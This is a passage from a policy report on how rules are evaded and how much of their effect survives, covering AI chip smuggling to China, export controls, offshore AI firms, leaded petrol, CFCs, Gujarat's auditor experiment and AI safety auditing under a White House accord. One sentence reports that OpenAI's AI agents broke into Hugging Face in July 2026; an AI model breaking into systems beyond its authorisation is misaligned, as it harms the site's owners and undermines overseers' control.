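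Both methods depend heavily on guesses. For example, if investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI treats this whole range as plausible and uses 25% as its central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion.

The table compares its result with those of a ChinaTalk analyst and of *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Epoch AI is the source for the ChinaTalk figures and the CNAS range.

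| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

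Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such mismatches are common, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach. It concludes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

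In March 2026, in one of several large cases, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, according to Fortune (2026), and the co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The indictment states that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

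In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, with smuggling over $300 million of hardware. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where no licence was needed, and freight companies then allegedly sent the servers on to China. The 27 servers bought for $7.6 million are part of this case.

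In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Most of the allegations in these cases remain unproven.

The incentives to smuggle chips are strong. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and selling them inside China is legal, so only part of the supply chain risks punishment. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

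The November 2026 rule makes the usual transit countries less useful to smugglers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is part of an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have suspended loans for some data centres there. McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries that exporters can still ship to without a licence, and wants the US government to monitor all large purchases of AI chips worldwide.

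Schneider reports in *Jensen Returns* that BIS also put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November. Foreign companies on this list need special permission to receive American technology. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at its data centres.

A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, a test much like the one British companies got around in the 1980s. BIS then suspended the new rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

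### The rules in December 2026

| Transaction | American rule |
| --- | --- |
| Selling chips up to the level of the H200 to buyers in China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case, under the conditions set in January 2026 |
| Selling more powerful AI chips to buyers in China | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
| Selling advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in other countries | Licence needed; officials normally refuse |
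| Selling advanced AI chips to about 45 listed countries | Licence needed, with exceptions |
| Supplying a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Renting computing power to Chinese companies inside the United States | No licence needed |

Data centres do not need a licence for computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. This exception may be hard to enforce, because officials would need to know what the chips are doing. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said how it will judge licence applications from data centres. If BIS approves most of them, the new rule's main effect will be more paperwork.

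The rule also tightens controls on foreign factories that make AI chips to Chinese designs. McGuire says China has illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Export controls cannot fully explain why China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But American companies would have bought more chips even without the controls, because they have much more money to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

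What Chinese companies say and do is better evidence. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours tight controls, points out that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages of computing power. Companies that could freely buy the best chips would have no reason to pay double for smuggled ones or train models in Thailand.

China also has no adequate substitute of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much Huawei can make, which weakens the common argument that the chip controls hand it the Chinese market and help it catch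 up.

There is also good evidence that the controls were weak for long periods. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the US, which would be unlikely if they were very scarce there. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggling added about 50% to the stock of AI chips that China had from legal imports and domestic production. Rented chips weakened the controls further. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's K3 suggest that Chinese developers could build strong models with redesigned or rented chips.

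The controls probably made computing power more expensive and less plentiful for Chinese developers but did not stop any of the leading ones. How far behind this put them is much less certain, because nobody knows how many chips they would have bought in an open market or how much the shortage pushed them to find more efficient methods. The period since 2022 is also a poor test of strict controls, because the US allowed redesigned chips for most of it and rentals for nearly all of it, and spent very little on enforcing the ban on smuggling.

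### Where AI companies choose to operate

The chip controls apply to American technology anywhere in the world, so a buyer cannot escape them just by moving. A law on the safety of AI models might be easier to avoid this way, because a company can train a model in one country and serve customers in another.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, warned of a coming "archipelago" of harmful AI modelled on offshore finance. In one of his examples, a company wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories, but its own country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, runs it in a rented data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He also points to shipping, where many owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules elsewhere. If owners can do this with huge ships that anyone can track, he argues, companies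 should find it easier with software.

Pollution research suggests a reason to doubt that frontier AI developers would move abroad to avoid regulation, since the most regulated industries turned out to be hard to move. Frontier developers need enormous data centres, scarce chips and specialised staff, and they have reputations and large customers to lose. Nussbaum accepted that this restrained the companies of 2023, but he expected models to become smaller and cheaper and spread to less careful owners. His warning is therefore more convincing for sites that make sexual deepfakes, which can already run on downloaded models, than for the few frontier developers.

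Governments have their own reasons to offer looser rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, analyses this as a game in which states use regulation to compete for the AI industry, while companies play states against each other and try to shape the rules. If each state writes its own law, companies can move to whichever state suits them, but they must deal with many conflicting laws if they want to sell everywhere. Countries with similar interests may agree on common rules to reduce both problems. Lancieri expects such agreements to be difficult because the stakes are high and national interests differ, and thinks countries may turn towards isolation instead.

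A move can also leave a company answering to two governments. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, while the US was restricting chip sales and investment in Chinese AI. When Meta agreed to buy the company that December, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal. The November chip rule accounts for moves like this by making exporters check who owns or controls a data centre's customers as well as where those customers are headquartered.

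Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images from the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation, and Apple delayed several AI features there because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. These companies left the market or delayed entering it rather than getting around the law.

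A company that wants European customers cannot escape the AI Act by moving abroad. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to some foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Companies often follow a large market's strict rules everywhere, because making separate versions would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

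The border carbon charge likewise taxes goods by where they are sold. Under both laws, the penalty for moving is the loss of a rich market. That is a serious threat to OpenAI or a Turkish steelmaker, but not to Nussbaum's Bermudan company, which has no lawful European business to lose and may have no assets there that a court could seize. The AI Act also has little power over a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and never offers it in Europe, even if an accident or theft involving the model would still harm Europeans.

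## How much of a rule's effect survives

In 1985 the EPA released a survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 American cities. Inspectors found obvious tampering with the pollution controls on 22% of them, and 14% were running on leaded petrol although they needed unleaded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (1985). By 1988, the lead used in American petrol had fallen to less than 1% of its 1970 peak, according to the EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives*. The rules achieved nearly all of their purpose even though millions of drivers got around them.

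People get around almost any rule that costs them money. Arguments about regulation often conflate this with the claim that workarounds undo the rule. Whether workarounds undo a rule depends on the displacement share.

### From apparent effect to net effect

The calculation is simple:

net effect = apparent effect × (1 − displacement share)

If the share is 0, the whole apparent effect is real. Between 0 and 1, part of it survives, and at 1 the rule has no effect. Above 1, the rule backfires, as British Columbia's shorter halibut season did. At the old daily catch, the shorter season would have reduced the total catch by 90%, but the total rose by 50%. That was 140 percentage points above the projected change, so the share was 140 ÷ 90, or about 1.56.

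The share of a rule's effect that is lost can also be negative. If a company applies a strict European rule to its products everywhere, the rule does more good than European figures show.

This version assumes that displaced activity does as much harm as the original, which is often wrong. A fuller version separates the part of the apparent effect that is false (f) from the part that has moved elsewhere (m), and multiplies the second by its harm relative to the original (h):

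net effect = apparent effect × (1 − f − m × h)

Suppose factories report cutting smoke by 100 tonnes, but 10 tonnes of the cut exist only on paper and 40 tonnes of smoke have moved to another region. If few people live there and each tonne does half as much harm, the net effect is 100 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2), equivalent to a cut of 70 tonnes. If the smoke moves to a crowded city and each tonne does two and a half times as much harm, the net effect is 100 × (1 − 0.1 − 1.0), or −10, equivalent to an increase of 10 tonnes. The rule has made matters worse in the second case, although 50% of the reported cut was false or displaced in both.

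The table applies the simple formula to some of the rules that people have got around.

| Rule | Apparent effect | Displacement share | Is the figure causal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US air monitors that run every sixth day | 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days | 83% | Yes, but Zou's estimate covers only last-minute cuts |
| Mexico City's Saturday driving ban | 17% less carbon monoxide | About 84% | Partly; Davis measured the actual fall, but the 17% is a forecast |
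| EU carbon limit for new cars | Better official fuel ratings | 65% | Partly; Reynaert and Sallee compared cars before and after |
| Age checks in American states | Restricted sites lose 50 of every 100 viewing hours | 80% | Partly; Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use |
| US ban on soft money | Parties lose $500 million | At most 50% through 527 groups | No; simple subtraction, which leaves out lobbying |
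| Carbon pricing | Lower emissions at home | 14% on average | No; model predictions, and later studies mostly found less |
| British Columbia's halibut season | 90% fewer fishing days | About 156% | No; simple before-and-after comparison |
| US controls on AI chips | Fewer chips sold to China | Unknown | No; nobody knows what China would have bought |

These shares measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared or averaged. The 83% for air monitors applies to one day's effort by local polluters, while the 65% for cars applies to most of what a major climate policy seemed to have achieved. The figure for age checks covers viewing by adults, whom the laws weren't meant to stop. A high share also doesn't prove that a rule was a mistake, since a rule that costs little can be worth having for a small effect.

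### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was the cheapest way to stop engines from knocking. It also damaged children's brains and raised adults' blood pressure. From the 1975 model year, the EPA required new cars with catalytic converters to use unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the converter. From 1979, the agency also limited the average amount of lead in each refinery's output. It tightened the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon in 1982 to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986, and banned lead from petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

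Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report an estimate that the refinery limits account for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came from the retirement of older cars. The 36% figure understates the effect of regulation, since the new cars needed unleaded petrol only because of the EPA's exhaust rules.

Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon more than leaded, so drivers had a reason to put leaded petrol in cars that required unleaded. The EPA had made carmakers fit a narrow fuel inlet that would not take a leaded nozzle, but owners could alter it. *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* estimated that misfueling raised late-model cars' emissions of hydrocarbons by about 4% and carbon monoxide by 1.6%. The refinery limits gradually reduced the amount of lead that misfueling could put into these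 cars. By 1988, the limit for leaded petrol was one-eleventh of what it had been in 1984.

From late 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell credits for the difference to one that used more, and from 1985 it could save them for later. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but large service stations found they could earn credits by adding alcohol to leaded petrol, and by early 1986 there were about 600 of these blenders. A station with 900 gallons at 1.1 grams of lead per gallon could add 100 gallons of alcohol, which lowered the average to 0.99 grams, and sell credits for 110 grams. The fuel supply as a whole still met the limit, and Newell and Rogers think blending was probably a cheap way to comply. But the blenders' reports were full of errors and overwhelmed the EPA's computer system.

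Other participants committed fraud, some by claiming credits for petrol they had never made. A false credit could change hands several times before the EPA noticed. According to GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency did not require anyone to verify the figures it received and did not know how many saved credits were outstanding. The EPA had begun auditing suspects in 1985, and in 1987 it proposed more than $54 million in penalties, three times the total for all previous years.

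The fraud could not have undone much of the gain. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams of lead credits in all, which is about 2% of the half million tons that the refinery limits kept out of the air. Even if every saved credit had been false, nearly all of the reduction would have been real. (This leaves out false credits that refineries traded without saving them.)

Hair samples support the official figures. University of Utah researchers measured lead in hair that Utah residents had grown over the past century. Lead levels fell from as much as 100 parts per million before the 1970s to 10 by 1990 and less than 1 in 2024, even though Americans were burning more petrol. *How Lead Exposure Changed Over a Century* (The Analytical Scientist, 2026) points out that petrol was not the only cause, because the area also had lead smelters.

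Other countries took longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Algeria, the last to stop selling it, did so in July 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports UNEP's estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The treaty has eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over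 Antarctica if current policies continue, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases that deplete it stay in the atmosphere for decades. At 10.5 million square miles, the 2026 ozone hole was the largest in ten years, mainly because of unusual weather over Antarctica. A NASA scientist quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much of these gases as it did in 2000.

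Smuggling began as soon as the rules started to bind. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs in the mid-1990s, but developing countries had ten more years, so the gases were scarce in rich countries while still plentiful in developing ones. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has investigated the trade undercover, describes a German company that bought CFC-12 in China when it sold for about $2 a kilogram there and $35 in Europe. The company told customers that the gas was recycled, which would have made it legal. A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the gas tested, and it was too pure to be recycled. A trader in China told the group's investigators that some of his clients avoided this problem by asking him to make new gas less pure.

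American officials estimated that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995. Worldwide, the illegal trade may have reached 38,000 tons a year, or about 20% of the legal trade, according to *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, a refrigerant industry paper. Between 1998 and mid-2003, a US task force secured guilty pleas or convictions in cases against 119 defendants. In 1997, members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to license imports and exports. Smuggling continued, but the market it supplied was shrinking.

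The most serious known violation came to light in 2018, when scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide from 2010. No country had reported making any. Other researchers traced about half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, according to Science News. The Environmental Investigation Agency found companies there illegally making and using the gas. It estimates the resulting emissions at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes between 2012 and 2019.

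After the discovery, Chinese authorities and industry acted, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen by about as much as they had risen. NOAA (2021) concluded that this prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. The evaders had hidden their factories, but scientists could still detect the gas because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where they can measure it without any government's cooperation.

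A lawful exemption may do more lasting damage. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators accepted this because they believed that only 0.5% would leak and that such use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that typically 3.6% leaks and that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. It calculates that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level around 2073 instead of 2066. Most of the companies are using the exemption as governments intended, so the delay is due less to a workaround than to a bad forecast that nobody corrected.

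Industry used more of the same chemicals where the exemption allowed it, which is also some evidence that the treaty caused the fall in controlled uses. The comparison is imperfect because part of the growth comes from making replacements for the banned gases. Some of those replacements, called HFCs, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

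### Air pollution from American factories

Between 1990 and 2008, emissions of the main air pollutants from American manufacturing fell by 60%, while output grew substantially. The Clean Air Act could explain this, but so could the closure of dirty factories that lost business to foreign competitors. In the second case, much of the improvement would be leakage, meaning that the pollution moved abroad.

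Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, first split the change into three parts:

change in emissions = change in total output + change in the mix of products + change in emissions per unit of each product

Almost all of the fall in pollution came from factories making the same kinds of product more cleanly. If the United States had stopped making dirty goods and imported them instead, its mix of products would have changed, but changes in the mix explained very little of the fall. Shapiro and Walker had data on 1,440 types of product, detailed enough to tell steel wire from cold-rolled steel sheet.

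More productive factories also tend to pollute less, so the fall in emissions could have come from rising productivity rather than regulation. To separate the causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model of trade and production and estimated what pollution tax would have led firms to behave as they did. For nitrogen oxides, this implied tax roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. They then let one cause at a time follow its actual path while holding the others at their 1990 levels. Changes in foreign competition alone would have left nitrogen oxide emissions only about 5% lower in 2008, while changes in regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall.

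One weakness is that the model estimates the strictness of regulation from how much firms polluted. If they cleaned up for a reason that the model leaves out, the estimate may wrongly attribute the cleanup to regulation. Two checks make this less likely. The implied tax on carbon dioxide, which the law did not regulate in this period, barely changed. When a trading scheme for nitrogen oxides began, the implied tax rose sharply in the states and industries that it covered, according to a summary published by the LSE.

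Manufacturers used continuous monitors or other direct measurements for only a little over half of the nitrogen oxide emissions they reported in 2008, so some of the 60% cut could be false. But the misreporting would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Power stations also made deep cuts under programmes such as the Acid Rain Program, and their chimney instruments make misreporting harder.

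The gains may not last. The EPA lost more than 4,000 employees, or 24% of its staff, in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Inside Climate News. Factories that have installed pollution controls still have to pay to run them.

### Which way the evidence is biased

Carmakers that cheat on tests get more news coverage than refineries that remove lead from their petrol as required. Researchers also prefer to study rules that make gaming easy to detect, such as those with a six-day schedule or a sudden step in a weight limit. Anyone who judges regulation from such cases will probably overestimate how many rules workarounds defeat.

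Hidden evasion makes a rule look more effective than it is. In the mid-1990s, American officials had seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs in total but estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in the previous year alone, according to the Minnesota Daily. A researcher who counted only seizures would have missed more than nine-tenths of the trade. Illegal makers of CFC-11 went undetected for about five years, even though scientists around the world were already measuring the chemical.

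Publicity makes people overestimate how many rules fail, while secrecy makes them underestimate the displacement share of a particular rule. The underestimate is worst where officials rely on what firms report about themselves, as the EPA did with lead credits. It matters less for avoidance, because people who think they are within the law have less to hide.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. People cite the rules on leaded petrol and the ozone layer because they worked, so these cases are weak evidence of how often rules work.

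Random audits reduce both biases, because they sample honest and dishonest people in their true proportions. The Danish tax experiment used random audits, and the EPA's 1985 vehicle survey came close. Another method is to measure the harm directly. For example, the lead in people's hair reflects both refineries' compliance and drivers' cheating, including cheating that nobody caught. This method doesn't work for campaign finance, because nobody can measure corruption directly. It mostly doesn't work for AI safety rules either, because many of the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened.

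### What the successes had in common

Lead and CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. The rules applied directly to the harmful substances rather than to proxies for them. A refiner could not redesign lead to fall outside the definition, and a laboratory could still identify CFC-12 in a cylinder that a smuggler had relabelled. There were also relatively few producers to watch. The EPA could check the lead use that refineries reported against sales by the companies that supplied the lead.

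Compliance was cheap too. Refiners could replace lead with other additives or better processing, at a real cost of less than 2 cents a gallon. CFC users could switch to other gases, and the treaty's fund paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010. This fits the theory of expected costs, which predicts that most firms will comply when compliance costs little, even if the authorities catch few violators.

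A fairly large number of small refiners committed most of the violations, though the EPA had expected a few large ones to do so. This fits the theory less well, because rich, well-advised firms should find workarounds most easily. Costs probably explain it. Small refineries lacked the equipment to make good petrol without lead, while several large companies had already bought it and could sell their spare credits. Those companies came to support the rules because strict limits hurt their competitors more than themselves.

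American manufacturing is the hardest of the successes to explain, because it involved many factories, dozens of overlapping rules and rising costs. Having few producers clearly helps, but this case shows that it is not essential. However, heavy industry is hard to move, and much of the law required firms to install equipment that an inspector could see. Once a factory has paid for a filter, switching it off saves only the running cost.

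Advanced AI shares one of these features: few companies make frontier models or the chips used to train them. But demand for CFCs faded as users switched to other gases, whereas Chinese developers still have no adequate substitute for American chips. Training compute is also a much looser proxy for harm than a gram of lead is.

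## How regulators close gaps and what the repairs cost

The harms that AI laws aim to prevent are much harder to measure than lead in petrol, so the laws' success will depend more on how governments word, check and enforce them. Regulators in older fields have tried to close gaps by changing all three, but these repairs have drawbacks.

### Auditors whom the audited firm does not choose

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories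 reported paying an average of 24,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

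- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

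The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked a sample of these factories and found that the ordinary audits were largely false. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit, and had placed 73% of them just below it, at 75 to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of factories above it. Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings were within the limits, about 29 percentage points fewer than auditors had reported.

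Under the new system, this excess of false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from hiring better auditors. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

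The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories. According to the regulator's records, it threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the factory exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behavior only where factories expected a serious penalty.

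Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

### The auditors in the White House accord

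On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

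The arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

| | Gujarat's new system | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | Not specified, but presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges | Nobody |
| Who receives the report | The regulator and the factory | The company's board committee |
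| Penalty for a bad result | Up to closure or loss of electricity | None |

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the document does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test a model or whether to publish the results. Funding is also unsettled, and many evaluators are small nonprofits that still need a viable business model, according to a computer scientist quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that payment is only one source of bias. Assessors may also own shares in a company they used to work for, or hope to work for the company they are assessing.

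OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators are an example. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

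Critics say this falls well short of the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve a research team's members and choose which staff they speak to. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

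A government could copy Gujarat's central fund fairly easily, by charging developers a fee and paying the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators and they need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work like this. They also note that a few well-known auditors may have more reputation to protect, though American financial auditing suggests that reputation alone is not enough.

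Back-checks would be the hardest repair to copy in AI regulation. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who say AI evaluations reveal little outside the specific settings tested. A different result from a second evaluator might therefore not show that the first was careless or dishonest. But a second team could at least detect invented or selectively reported results by repeating the same tests on the same version of the model.

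### Continuous measurement and a price for missing data

In the 1970s, American power companies had to meet limits on sulphur dioxide in the air near their plants. They built more than 400 tall chimneys, which cleaned the local air by sending the gas high enough to fall as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes this as one of the ironies behind the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990.

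The program limited total emissions instead. From 2000, it capped about 3,200 generating units at a combined 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. The government gave each plant free allowances, each permitting one ton, which owners could use, sell or save. A taller chimney no longer helped, because every ton counted wherever it landed. Moving production from one covered plant to another didn't help either. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered faced an automatic fine of $2,000 per ton, which inflation adjustments had raised to about $5,053 by 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025).

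Most plants had to install instruments that measured emissions continuously. This removed the problem of predictable test days but gave plants a reason to let the instruments fail when emissions were high. The Acid Rain Program fills gaps in the data with values that become harsher as the gaps grow longer or more frequent, whereas the rules on outdoor air monitors ignore missing days. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* gives the values for sulphur dioxide.

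| Share of hours with valid data | What the plant must report for a missing hour |
| --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Gap of up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after. Longer gap: a level that only 10% of recent readings exceeded |
| 90 to 95% | Gap of up to 8 hours: the same average. Longer gap: a level that only 5% of recent readings exceeded |
| 80 to 90% | The highest recent reading |
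| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could possibly emit |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid readings. In a longer gap, the plant must use the average of the readings before and after the gap if that is higher. Each ton reported this way uses up an allowance, so a broken instrument usually costs the plant money. A plant with a reliable instrument could still hide a few bad hours, but hiding many would move it into a harsher row.

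Plants reported real measurements for 99.4% of operating hours from 2015 to 2019, according to the EPA (2021), which credits the incentive to avoid high substitute values. The legal duty to keep the instruments working may have mattered as much. Schmalensee and Stavins wrote in 2012 that the market for sulphur allowances had virtually collapsed after court decisions and new regulations, so using a few extra allowances probably cost little by then.

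Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 5.1 million in 2010, and compliance with the Acid Rain Program was nearly 100%. By 2022 emissions were down to 852,000 tons, according to the EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). The program caused only part of this decline. About a third of the early reductions came from the deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* also credits later regulations and changes in the energy sector. The program's estimated benefits were $59 billion to $116 billion a year, mostly from better health, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

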